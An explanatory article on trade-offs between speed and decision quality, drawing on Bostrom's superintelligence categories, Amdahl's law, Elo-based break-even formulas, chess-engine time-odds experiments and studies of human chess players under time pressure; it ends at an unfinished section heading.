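# When speed beats quality in contests and teams of humans and AI

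## What speed, cost and decision quality mean here

How well a decision-maker does depends on how good its choices are and how quickly it makes them, and faster choices are usually worse. A chess player with three minutes on the clock plays worse moves than the same player with two hours. A programmer who has to finish by Friday leaves in more bugs than one who has another month. If the decision-makers themselves differ, it is harder to judge when a faster but worse one outperforms a slower, better one.

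Chess is convenient for studying when speed beats quality because every serious game has a clock and a result, organisers can handicap either side by a known amount, and a chess engine (a program that plays chess) can grade each move afterwards. Decision quality means how good a single choice is. The usual measure in chess is how much worse a move is than the best one a strong engine finds. The question also matters outside chess, because AI systems now do research and programming much faster than the people who have to oversee them.

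### Equal clock time, equal cost, unlimited time

Who wins depends on what limits the two sides share. If they get equal clock time, as in an ordinary tournament game, the faster one can fit in more thinking or more attempts. If they get equal budgets, a cheap worker may make a hundred attempts for the price of one by an expensive expert, and it hardly matters who finishes first. If both can take as long as they like, speed doesn't matter, only the best result each side can reach.

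These contests are easy to confuse. For example, the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group* points out that "human-level AI" can mean a machine that matches a human at any price or one that does so for the same price as a human.

AI companies now sell speed as a separate product. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a mode for two of them that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the standard price. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*, the model is the same and its capability is unchanged. In the same amount of time, the fast version can do up to 2.5 times as much work as the standard one, but on the same budget it does half as much, because every token (a word or piece of a word) costs double. With unlimited time and money, the two perform equally well. The equal-budget result depends on the price, and Willison (2026) noted that at the launch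 in February 2026, a 2.5-fold speed-up cost six times the normal price.

Thinking less is a cheaper way to be fast. According to Anthropic's *fast mode* guide for its programming tool, the paid mode keeps quality the same at a higher cost, while a lower "effort" setting cuts thinking time and may lower quality on complex tasks. Like the lower setting, a chess player who moves after five seconds trades quality for speed.

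### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intellect. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) had already treated an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as different events.

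*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) reproduces Bostrom's illustration of pure speed, an emulated human brain running at 10,000 times the biological rate. The emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but a dropped teacup would seem to it to take several hours to fall, because thinking faster does not speed up the rest of the world. If the thesis needed an experiment that takes a week, the emulation would wait a week, or about 190 years of its own thinking time.

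*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter, gives the everyday example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Each of Bostrom's categories describes one kind of advantage, but real contestants mix them. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets its threshold for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. That standard combines collective ability with speed. The contests that matter here involve a different mix, because the faster side has a disadvantage in quality.

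### Serial speed and parallel copies

Serial speed is how fast one worker completes steps that must follow one another. The alternative is to have more workers work in parallel, which for software means running more copies. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, explain the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver must make a long chain of deductions in order. Many easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

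Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, puts a number on this. If a fraction f of a job must run in sequence, then n equal workers speed up the whole job by

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

which never exceeds 1/f. When a tenth of the work is serial, a hundred workers finish about nine times sooner and a million workers not quite ten times sooner. One worker with a hundred times the serial speed finishes a hundred times sooner. Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems, including mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, have this serial character. They also concede two limits: their arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem, so typical cases may still split up nicely, and an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough.

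*Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, and at least as well, because a group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The exception is that groups combine different knowledge and approaches. The guide's answer is that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. This is true in principle, but it assumes the system does vary its approach.

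Serial speed is also harder to buy than copies. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models what happens when a company spreads one language model over more and more chips. Each chip spends less time reading its share of the model from memory, but the chips must also exchange results at every layer, and that delay grows with the number of chips. Past a certain point, an extra chip slows the language model down, so there is a minimum time per token however much the customer spends. In a simple version of Erdil's analysis, which ignores limits on network bandwidth, running a large model at top speed costs about three times the lowest possible cost per token. A customer who wants more speed has to wait for better hardware or a different design, or run copies instead.

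### Better decisions or more decisions

Extra speed can go into thinking longer about each choice or into making more choices. Chess players mostly have to think longer, because they can't take moves back. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can instead make many attempts, testing each one and discarding the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A worker who succeeds one time in five therefore has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, which is better than a more skilled worker's single attempt at 60%, provided someone can recognise the success.

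Extra attempts also help less when their failures aren't independent. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on 167 programming problems. A single attempt was right about 62% of the time. With eight attempts, and the hidden tests used to pick the best one, the figure rose to 78%. If each attempt had an independent 62% chance on every problem, eight attempts would have reached nearly 100%. The gain was smaller because some problems were too hard for the model, and repetition did little for those.

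Gu and colleagues also compared fresh attempts with repeated revision of one attempt. Fresh attempts did better on both competition mathematics and code. Applying the same selection method to the revisions did not close the gap. Input length did not explain it either, since padding the input with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy about the same. But the revised answers were more similar to one another than the fresh attempts were, and the models did far less thinking when revising.

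*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite, with sequential reasoning ahead of parallel voting across several open models. The results may differ partly because the two papers compared the methods differently. Gu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of solutions, and a revision used much less thinking than a fresh attempt. *The Sequential Edge* gave both the same amount of computation, which is closer to a comparison at equal cost.

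### Elo ratings and handicaps

To weigh speed against quality, both have to go on one scale. In chess that scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated R against an opponent rated R′, the expected score is

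E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 300 points stronger has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.75)), or about 0.85. Over a hundred games, that could be 85 wins and 15 losses, or 70 wins and 30 draws; the formula does not distinguish between them. Only rating differences between players in the same pool are meaningful. A rating of 2500 on one website need not represent the same strength as 2500 on another, or on a list of engines that play only each other.

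The time control is the thinking time each player gets. It is written as minutes for the game plus seconds added per move, so "3+2" gives each player three minutes plus two seconds per move, or 4 minutes and 20 seconds over 40 moves. Organisers can make a match between unequal players closer by giving the stronger one less time, a handicap called time odds. One minute against five is time odds of five to one. They can also remove some of the stronger player's pieces at the start, which is called piece odds. A player who gives knight odds begins without a knight. Time odds show directly how much skill a given amount of speed can replace, while piece odds give the weaker player an advantage on the board without changing the clocks.

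### The break-even speed

A simple model connects time with rating:

strength = base + g × log₂(time)

The logarithm counts doublings, and g, the gain per doubling, is the number of Elo points a player gains when its thinking time or computing power doubles. If g is 50, a player whose thinking time goes from 3 minutes to 12 has doubled it twice and gains 100 points.

Now take two players on the same clock with the same g. One is worse by D points when both do the same amount of thinking, but it thinks s times as fast. Its speed is worth g × log₂(s) points, so it comes out ahead when

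g × log₂(s) > D, or equivalently s > 2^(D/g)

For a deficit of 300 points and a g of 50, the exponent is 6 and the break-even speed is 64 times the opponent's. If g is only 20, the exponent is 15 and the break-even speed is about 33,000 times. The deficit has not changed at all. The speeds for some other values show how steep the relation is:

| Quality deficit | g = 20 | g = 50 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
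| 100 points | 32× | 4× | 2× |
| 300 points | about 33,000× | 64× | 8× |
| 600 points | about 1 billion× | about 4,100× | 64× |

If the deficit doubles, the speed ratio needed to make up for it is squared. At break-even, the faster player is only evenly matched with its opponent. In the 300-point case with a g of 50, a player 128 times as fast is one doubling past break-even, so it is 50 points ahead and has an expected score of about 0.57.

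The formula is a local approximation, because g falls as time grows. In a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the engine tester hippke put the gain at about 300 points per doubling with very little computing power, about 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and about 30 after about ten doublings. Another commenter thought 70 was somewhat high. A single value of g is adequate over a few doublings but unreliable over fifteen, so the figure of 33,000 is better read as "a very large number" than as a forecast.

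Falling returns to speed can make it impossible to break even. Suppose the first doubling of speed is worth 50 points and each later one is worth four fifths of the one before. Any number of doublings then adds up to less than 250 points, so no amount of speed can make up a 300-point deficit.

The length of the game also matters when the two players have different values of g, as people and engines generally do. Suppose the slower player gains 80 points per doubling and the faster one gains 40, and the faster one leads by 200 points when each has one minute. Each time both clocks double, that lead shrinks by 40 points. The players are level at 32 minutes, and the slower player is the favourite in any longer game.

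## Chess engines with more or less time to think

The gain from each doubling of thinking time is easiest to measure in chess engines, because a tester can play a program against a copy of itself and change only the time each gets. Hobbyists and engine developers have run many such matches. They have also played old engines against new ones with unequal time, which shows how much extra speed a worse program needs to match a better one.

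### How search turns time into strength

Many of these tests use Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed engine that has won most of the major computer championships of recent years. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine goes through its own moves and the opponent's replies and gives each resulting position a number, called the evaluation. It picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply, then repeats the process, looking one half-move (a "ply") deeper each time, until its time runs out.

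An exhaustive search can't get very deep. With 30 legal moves in each position, every extra ply means 30 times the work, and even an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second would stop at a depth of 8 or 10. Stockfish gets much deeper by pruning (skipping moves that look poor) and by searching doubtful moves less deeply and important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At high depths, each extra ply multiplies its work by only about 1.5. Doubling the time therefore adds between one and two plies, compared with a fifth of a ply for an exhaustive search.

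Pruning sacrifices some quality for speed. Stockfish skips more than 90% of moves, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, the older engine ProDeo played Stockfish 8 with both searching to the same depth. ProDeo scored 92% at four plies but only 30% at twelve. Stockfish does worse at shallow depths because it skips so much, but it searches each ply quickly, and on a normal clock it gets well past the depth where pruning becomes an advantage.

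### Engines against slower copies of themselves

In October 2021 the same site, rebel13.nl, published time-odds matches for the two strongest engines of the day, Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5. Copies of each engine played one another with an average of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds per move, and a rating program then fitted one rating to each copy. The gains in Elo points were:

| Thinking time per move | Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Stockfish 14 |
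|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 55 | 37 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 47 | 35 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | 44 | 15 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 34 | 27 |

With sixteen times the thinking time, Dragon gained 180 rating points and Stockfish gained 114. Dragon's gain per doubling fell steadily, as one would expect with diminishing returns. Stockfish's fell to 15 points and then rose to 27 for the last doubling, which is probably noise. Each rating is based on between 1,000 and 2,750 games, with the fewest at 16 seconds, and the totals imply only about 250 direct games between the 8-second and 16-second copies of Stockfish. The 16-second copy scored 53.4% in those games, a lead of 24 points with a 95% margin of error of about 14. The 8-second copy led the 4-second copy by 15 points, with a margin of about 10. These leads are too close to show that the last doubling helped more than the one before it.

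Weaker engines gained more from extra time. Stockfish 11, rated about 3500, gained 88 points from the first doubling and 54 from the fourth. Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700, gained between 112 and 124 points from each doubling. The project took 35,750 games and about 12 days on 20 processor cores.

An older series on the site, with Stockfish 9, covers longer games. Doubling the thinking time added 109 points when the faster side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when it had 20 minutes. The gain appears to stop shrinking after about five minutes, with figures of 46, 52 and 45 from there on, but the last two come from 100 games each and have error margins of around 40 points.

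Noise on this scale can also produce false discoveries. Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, reports a new search method that seemed to match the standard one while running 4.8 times as fast, but the ratings had a margin of error of 89 points. When the two methods played thousands of games against each other, the new one was about 200 points weaker for the same amount of search. With equal time they were about level, because the new method's speed roughly made up for its weaker play.

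Extra processors partly substitute for extra time. In older tests on the Stockfish developers' *Useful data* page, eight times the thinking time added 218 points in games of one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. Eight parallel threads added 179, or about 82% of that gain, which is a smaller loss than there would be in many serial tasks.

### What self-play and draws do to the numbers

Matches between copies of one engine tend to overstate the gain from extra time. The copy with more time searches most of the same positions as its opponent and then looks further ahead, so the extra depth decides most of the games that aren't drawn. Depth matters less against a different engine, which evaluates positions differently and makes different mistakes. Testing a new version of an engine against an old one inflates the gain in the same way. Stockfish's own tests put version 13 at 631 points above version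 3, but the difference was 379 on a public rating list with many different engines.

In *Real engine ELO*, engine tester John Kominek replied to De Billoëz (2026) with a more extreme case. Kominek gave several versions of Stockfish increasing amounts of search, and above a certain amount each version played only copies of itself. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000 without levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10, yet these ratings put the older versions far ahead. Self-play also rated Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11, although Stockfish 11 scored 55.6% against it over 648 games with equal search.

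Draws have the opposite effect and hide real differences in strength. The Stockfish FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, 19 wins to 2 would correspond to about 390. At long time controls, top engines that start from balanced positions draw nearly every game, so the measured gain from more time must be small. A participant in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* pointed out that an engine with an hour to think still picks much better moves than one with a second. The extra draws probably just mean that both sides play more carefully.

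To get around this, testers start games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. Each engine plays both sides, and the better one wins more of the pairs. *Useful data* has results for both kinds of opening from matches between Stockfish 17, released in 2024, and Stockfish 14, from 2021. Stockfish 17 always had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, and each match ran to about 72,000 games, so noise is not a concern. Its lead in Elo points was:

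| Time for Stockfish 14 | Balanced openings | Unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 19 | 88 |
| 8 times as much | 7 | 46 |

Stockfish 14 evidently kept improving at about the same rate with each doubling. With unbalanced openings, the first two doublings reduced the lead by 38 points each and the third by 42. With balanced openings, the first two reduced it by about 26 points each and the third by only 12, because by the last match 92% of the game pairs ended level.

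### Whether the best engines still gain from more time

In a March 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to be worth about 70 Elo points and that top engines now gain "almost 0 elo points" from it. Another forum member objected that if doubling the time gained nothing, halving it would lose nothing, and one could keep halving it forever. H. G. Muller replied that in any game, playing strength must eventually level off as thinking time increases, since an engine with enough time would solve the game.

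Blass is right about rating points between top engines in long games from balanced openings. If the claim is that more time no longer leads to better moves, the results with unbalanced openings count against it, at least up to eight minutes per game. The effect of more time is less certain at classical time controls, where large tests would be very expensive.

Stockfish 14, rated about 3700 on the list that rebel13.nl used, still gained from every doubling of thinking time up to 16 seconds per move. In *Doubling of time control*, a participant named Laskos had extrapolated from tests of the engine Komodo and concluded that doubling would be worth nothing at a rating of 3700 to 3800, with every game a draw. That prediction of a ceiling came too soon, though the two rating lists are not the same, so this is only a rough check.

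### Faster hardware against better software

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much of the progress in chess engines came from faster computers and how much from better programs. Some might also come from programs adapting to faster computers, for instance by using far more memory than an old machine had. Christiano suggested slowing a new engine down until an old one can match it on old hardware, and speeding the old engine up until it can match the new one on modern hardware. If the speedup needed on modern hardware is much larger than the slowdown needed on old hardware, adaptation is the likely reason.

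In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested how much more computing power an old engine needs to match a newer one. Hippke first used Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so Hippke couldn't measure the gap. Hippke then used two versions of Stockfish that were closer together, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, with a range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish.

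Better software was worth five doublings of speed and faster hardware was worth three, so hardware supplied three eighths of the total progress from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new machine. Stockfish 3 on a 2021 computer would still need to be four times as fast to match Stockfish 13 on a 2013 computer.

Hippke calculated the split differently and attributed 30–50% of the improvement to hardware. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing power, which is half of the 379-point gap on the public list and 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. This estimate of hardware's share is too high because both gaps come from engines running on equal machines, so they contain only the software progress. Adding the 189 points to each gap to get the total improvement lowers the hardware share to between 23% and 33%. Hippke also tested only games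 of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer games would give similar results.

Later figures from *Useful data* suggest that the length of the game does matter. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in games of ten seconds plus 0.1 per move. In games of one minute plus 0.6, it needed about 16 times as much, though this figure is extrapolated from published results that stop at 8 times. With equal time and unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 led by about 165 points at both game lengths, but the gain from each doubling of time fell from about 60 points in the shorter games to about 40 in the longer ones. With those values, the break-even formula gives about 7 times and 17 times. The extra time an older program needs to match a newer one therefore depends on the length of the game, and part of the newer program's advantage appears only when it has enough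 time.

In longer games, an engine needs more extra time to make up each rating point, so a smaller rating gap doesn't mean that better software matters less. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18 is 395 points ahead of Stockfish 11 at a short time control, 244 at a long one and 225 at a very long one.

For the same reason, converting rating gains into speed-ups at a fixed rate is risky. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) does this for Stockfish, at about 99 points per doubling. For Hippke's two versions, that rate gives a 14-fold speed-up using the rating gain from the public list, or 83-fold using the gain from Stockfish's own tests, while the direct matches gave 32-fold. The rate agrees with a line that the Stockfish developers recommend only for speed-ups of less than about 5%.

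Over longer periods, the effects of hardware and software are harder to separate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, but later programs also had better software, which probably explains some of those points. Katja Grace's 2013 study, which *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises, estimated the return to a hardware doubling and attributed the remaining improvement to software. It found that software gains were roughly 50–100% as large as hardware gains across chess, Go and several other fields.

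Software did better than that in Hippke's comparison, which included an unusual jump. In 2020 Stockfish 12 began using a small neural network to evaluate positions, which hand-written rules had done before. In very fast games it was about 175 points stronger than Stockfish 11. Progress since then has been slower but steady. In 2026 the Stockfish project reported gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19.

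Even a hundredfold time advantage can fail to make up for older software. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci gave Houdini 6.03, one of the top engines of 2018, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and gave Stockfish 18 9 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. Stockfish won 65.5 to 34.5. At the same odds against 20 other modern engines, Houdini had scored 52.5% after 240 games. The extra time was thus worth about as much as the software progress from Houdini to a typical strong engine of the 2020s, but less than the progress from Houdini to Stockfish 18.

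### Strong but slow machines in 1997

Chess in 1997 is a counterexample to the claim, sometimes made by people who expect AI to speed up quickly, that once a computer can do a task at all, it does it far faster than a human. That year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it was a supercomputer. Engines on home computers played at a rating of about 2400 to 2500, while Kasparov's was about 2800.

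Deep Blue's designers expected a gain of 200 rating points from every tenfold increase in speed. By that rule, a home computer would have needed 30 to 100 times its normal thinking time to play at Kasparov's level. At a tournament pace of three minutes per move, that is 1.5 to 5 hours per move. This is a rough estimate, and home computers may have run out of memory first. Kasparov would also have had to stay on the normal clock, because strong humans probably still gained more than engines from very long thinking times.

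The claim is also partly true by definition. People usually say a machine has mastered a game when it wins under human time limits. A program that could beat the champion only by taking five hours per move doesn't yet count as having mastered it, so there are few known examples of machines that play well but slowly.

The gap closed within a few years. According to Kominek, programs on home computers became competitive with elite grandmasters in about 2000. Much of this came from faster hardware. In benchmarks that Hippke collected, a home processor from 1999 ran Stockfish 8 about 20 times as fast as one from 1995. At that rate, a speedup of 30 to 100 times would take four and a half to six years, so better programs probably helped too.

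Better programs could have closed the gap even on the old machines. Hippke slowed Stockfish 8, from 2016, to the speed of a 1997 home computer and estimated its rating at about 3000, well above Kasparov's. By the same estimate, it would have matched Kasparov, given the same time to think, on a home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue won.

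## Human chess players on the clock

The effect of thinking time is harder to measure in people than in engines, because human players decide how long to think about each move and spend their time unevenly. In a time-odds match between engines, the tester sets how long each side thinks. Records of human games can even make thinking look harmful. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated 2500 or more, about grandmaster level, and found that faster moves were better.

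### Why quick moves tend to be good moves

Each player in these games had at least two hours. The paper excludes the first 15 moves on each side, which professionals often know by heart, and compares each later move with Stockfish 14's choice. The players chose the engine's move 56.5% of the time and took an average of 2.7 minutes per move. The chance that a move matched the engine's choice fell by 2.3 percentage points with each extra minute spent on it.

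The obvious explanation is that players think longer about harder positions. To allow for this, Sunde and colleagues compare each move only with the same player's other moves in the same game, and adjust for the move number, which side stands better, and the time left on the clock. They also adjust for difficulty, measured by the number of positions Stockfish has to examine to reach a fixed depth and by the gap between the best move and the second best. When the best move is about 1.7 pawns better than the next one, players choose about 50 seconds sooner than when the two are equal, and they find the best move 19 percentage points more often. With all these controls, an extra minute of thought still goes with a drop of 1.6 points.

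The effect is small when mistakes are measured in pawns: an extra minute of thinking is associated with a loss of about a hundredth of a pawn. The paper also suggests that long thinking helps least in complex positions, but the evidence is weak because the pattern reverses under that measure.

Sunde and colleagues explain the main result with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists normally apply to simple choices, such as one between two candy bars. While a player thinks, evidence for one move over another builds up, mixed with random noise. After time t it stands at

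Z = δt + αB

where δ, the drift, is how clearly one move is better, α is the amount of noise, and B is a continuous random walk. The player makes a choice when Z reaches a threshold, b for one move or −b for the other. If the threshold stays fixed, the chance of choosing correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−2δb/α²)) and the average thinking time is (b/δ) × tanh(δb/α²).

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Take a clear position with a drift of 0.3 per minute and an unclear one with a drift of 0.05, and set α² to 0.2. The player either waits for the full amount of evidence (b = 1) or settles for half of it (b = 0.5):

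| Evidence required | Clear position | Unclear position |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% correct, 3.0 minutes | 62% correct, 4.9 minutes |
| Half | 82% correct, 1.1 minutes | 56% correct, 1.2 minutes |

In each row, the faster decision is the more accurate one. But a player who has to hurry moves from the top row to the bottom one and becomes less accurate in both positions. Tournament records mostly contain comparisons within a row, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if an organiser cut everyone's time.

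In this simple version, perfect controls for clarity would remove the link between speed and quality. The paper uses a version in which the player doesn't know beforehand how much the moves differ in quality. A player who sees the answer at once stops thinking, while one who has thought for ten minutes without finding a favourite can infer that the moves are probably close and will settle for less evidence. Long thinks therefore happen disproportionately when the player didn't understand the position, and the engine's measures of difficulty only partly capture that.

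*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) shows how strong this selection can be. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical tests for cheating at chess, converts the quality of a set of moves into the rating of a player who typically plays that well. At the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, players rated 2000 to 2200 performed at a rating of 3235 on moves that took them at most ten seconds, and 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. In the under-eight sections of that year's World Cadet Championships, where the average rating was about 1600, the figures were 2860 and 650.

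Many of these small children's quick moves were probably obvious ones, such as recapturing a piece, which would explain why they seem to play like a world champion when they move within ten seconds. Regan says of long thinking that "it's a bad sign", which is a better interpretation than saying that it does harm. He also gives an example of difficulty that an engine-based measure can miss, from a 2023 game between Hans Niemann and Sam Shankland. Niemann had many unpleasant options and went on to lose, but Regan's measure showed little risk on the next move because the crisis was still far off.

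### What players lose when they have less time

Comparing classical, rapid and blitz games gets closer to the effect of time itself, because the rules set the total for the whole game. Regan measured the quality of play at two fast time controls against classical chess, with error margins of about 25 points:

| Time control | Time per player for 60 moves | Move quality in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
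| Classical | about 150 minutes | baseline |
| Rapid, 15+10 | 25 minutes | 240 lower |
| Blitz, 3+2 | 5 minutes | 575 lower |

The blitz figure is close to the gap of about 600 points between blitz and classical play when humans get rook odds against the engine Leela. A player making rapid-quality moves against an equally strong opponent making classical-quality moves would have an expected score of about 20%, or under 4% with blitz-quality moves.

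Going from 5 minutes to 25 is 2.3 doublings and gains 335 points, or about 144 per doubling. Going from 25 minutes to 150 is 2.6 doublings and gains 240, or about 93 per doubling. Humans have diminishing returns too, but at classical speeds they gain more from a doubling than the 15 to 55 points that the top engines of 2021 gained in the rebel13.nl matches. This may reflect playing strength rather than a difference in how humans think, since the weaker engine Fruit 2.1, which is closer to human strength, gained more than 110 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because the engine figures come from game results and Regan's come from the quality of moves.

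The loss looks much smaller in an older comparison. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count blunders in games between top grandmasters, where a blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move. The same players made 6.85 in rapid games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, with less than 30 seconds per move. In games with 50 moves per side, that is about one blunder every two classical games and two every three rapid games.

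Chabris and Hearst called this a substantial loss. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that a more than sixfold cut in thinking time had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%. Whether that increase is large depends on how often weaker players blunder, which neither side knew. Regan's scale relates the quality of moves to ratings, so it can be used to estimate the loss from a sixfold cut, which comes to roughly 240 rating points. Gobet's own criticism of the method also suggests that the blunder count understates the loss, because it omits small errors, and top players lose more games through many small errors than through one large one.

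The number of blunders also depends on the program used to count them. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, analyzed the same rapid games with a newer engine and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They did not recount the classical games, so their figure can't be compared with the earlier 5.02. They found 5.84 in the Monaco rapid games of 2002 to 2007. They think players had adapted to faster tournament chess, but the later players also had higher ratings.

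Experiments show the same pattern. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave chess players difficult positions and compared the moves they preferred after a little thought with those they preferred after more. The extra thinking helped, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), contrary to the popular idea that experts do best to trust their first impression. The kind of position also matters. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022), Medvegy, Raab and colleagues asked players for a quick choice and then a considered one. The less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially when hurried.

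Time pressure also seems to make players choose worse moves even when they think for just as long. In data from Sunde and colleagues, players found the best move 4.3 percentage points less often between moves 30 and 39, just before they received extra time at move 40, than at other stages of the game. This comparison adjusts for the time they spent on each move. Stress or the effort of watching the clock may be part of the reason.

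Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, compared professional players with a chess engine limited to roughly human strength, and used a much stronger engine to grade both. Players with less time left did worse relative to the limited engine. But their faster moves did better, even though these moves differed from the limited engine's choices more often. Strittmatter and colleagues attribute this to intuition and experience. Both findings can hold because a player who is short of time has to hurry, while one who moves quickly with plenty of time left usually already knows what to do.

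Regan's seniors show the same contrast. They played at a level of 2175 overall, and seemed to play at 3235 when they chose to move quickly. When they had to move quickly because they had three minutes or less left for the rest of the game, their level fell to 1540, give or take 280 points, although the positions were about as risky as usual.

### Where players spend their thinking time

Chess players with less time can make most of their cuts in positions that need little thought, if they can tell which those are. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people do this, using 12.5 million games played in 2019 on Lichess, a free chess website. Time limits ranged from one minute per player to thirty minutes plus increments.

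For each position they compared the move Stockfish picks at a depth of 1, almost without looking ahead, with the best move it finds at a depth of 15. The benefit of thinking is

benefit = U(deep choice) − U(shallow choice)

where U is the probability of winning from the resulting position, leaving the clock aside and using the deep search to judge both moves. In one of their examples, the shallow search recommends capturing a pawn with the queen. The deeper search finds that this lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and offers a trade of queens instead. The benefit is large there, but it is zero wherever both searches pick the same move.

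At all eleven time controls, players spent longer on positions where thinking helped more. They spent on average about 0.67 seconds longer per move in one-minute games, and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, when thinking added 0.4 to their chance of winning than when it added nothing. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest. Shallow Stockfish might resemble a strong player's first impression more than a weak player's, so Russek and colleagues repeated the test with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players and found the same pattern.

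Within a single player's game, thinking time was only weakly correlated with its benefit, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, partly because players cannot know what thinking will reveal before they do it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their values are uncertain. This predicted thinking times better. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when their likely first choice was already the best move. The extra time did not improve the move, but they could not have known that in advance.

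The paper also measures how much using up time reduces a player's chance of winning, by comparing players in equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Each extra second reduces that chance by more than the one before, so a benefit twice as large justifies less than twice the thinking time. Players roughly followed this pattern, but as their time ran down, they sped up less than they should have according to the calculation.

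Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, looked at whether the extra time led to better moves. They controlled for difficulty by choosing two positions that each came up more than 12,000 times, in games from one minute to fifteen minutes plus increments. In one, thinking had no benefit, and players' moves were about equally good at every speed. In the other, thinking had a benefit of about 0.15, and players with more time found better moves, though the improvement soon levelled off. Weaker players gained the most, because stronger players already chose well in the fastest games. Two positions are a small sample, and players choose their time controls, so some of the difference may come from who plays fast games.

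Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) with a simpler board game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. With more time per move, people looked further ahead but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

### Kasparov's simultaneous exhibitions

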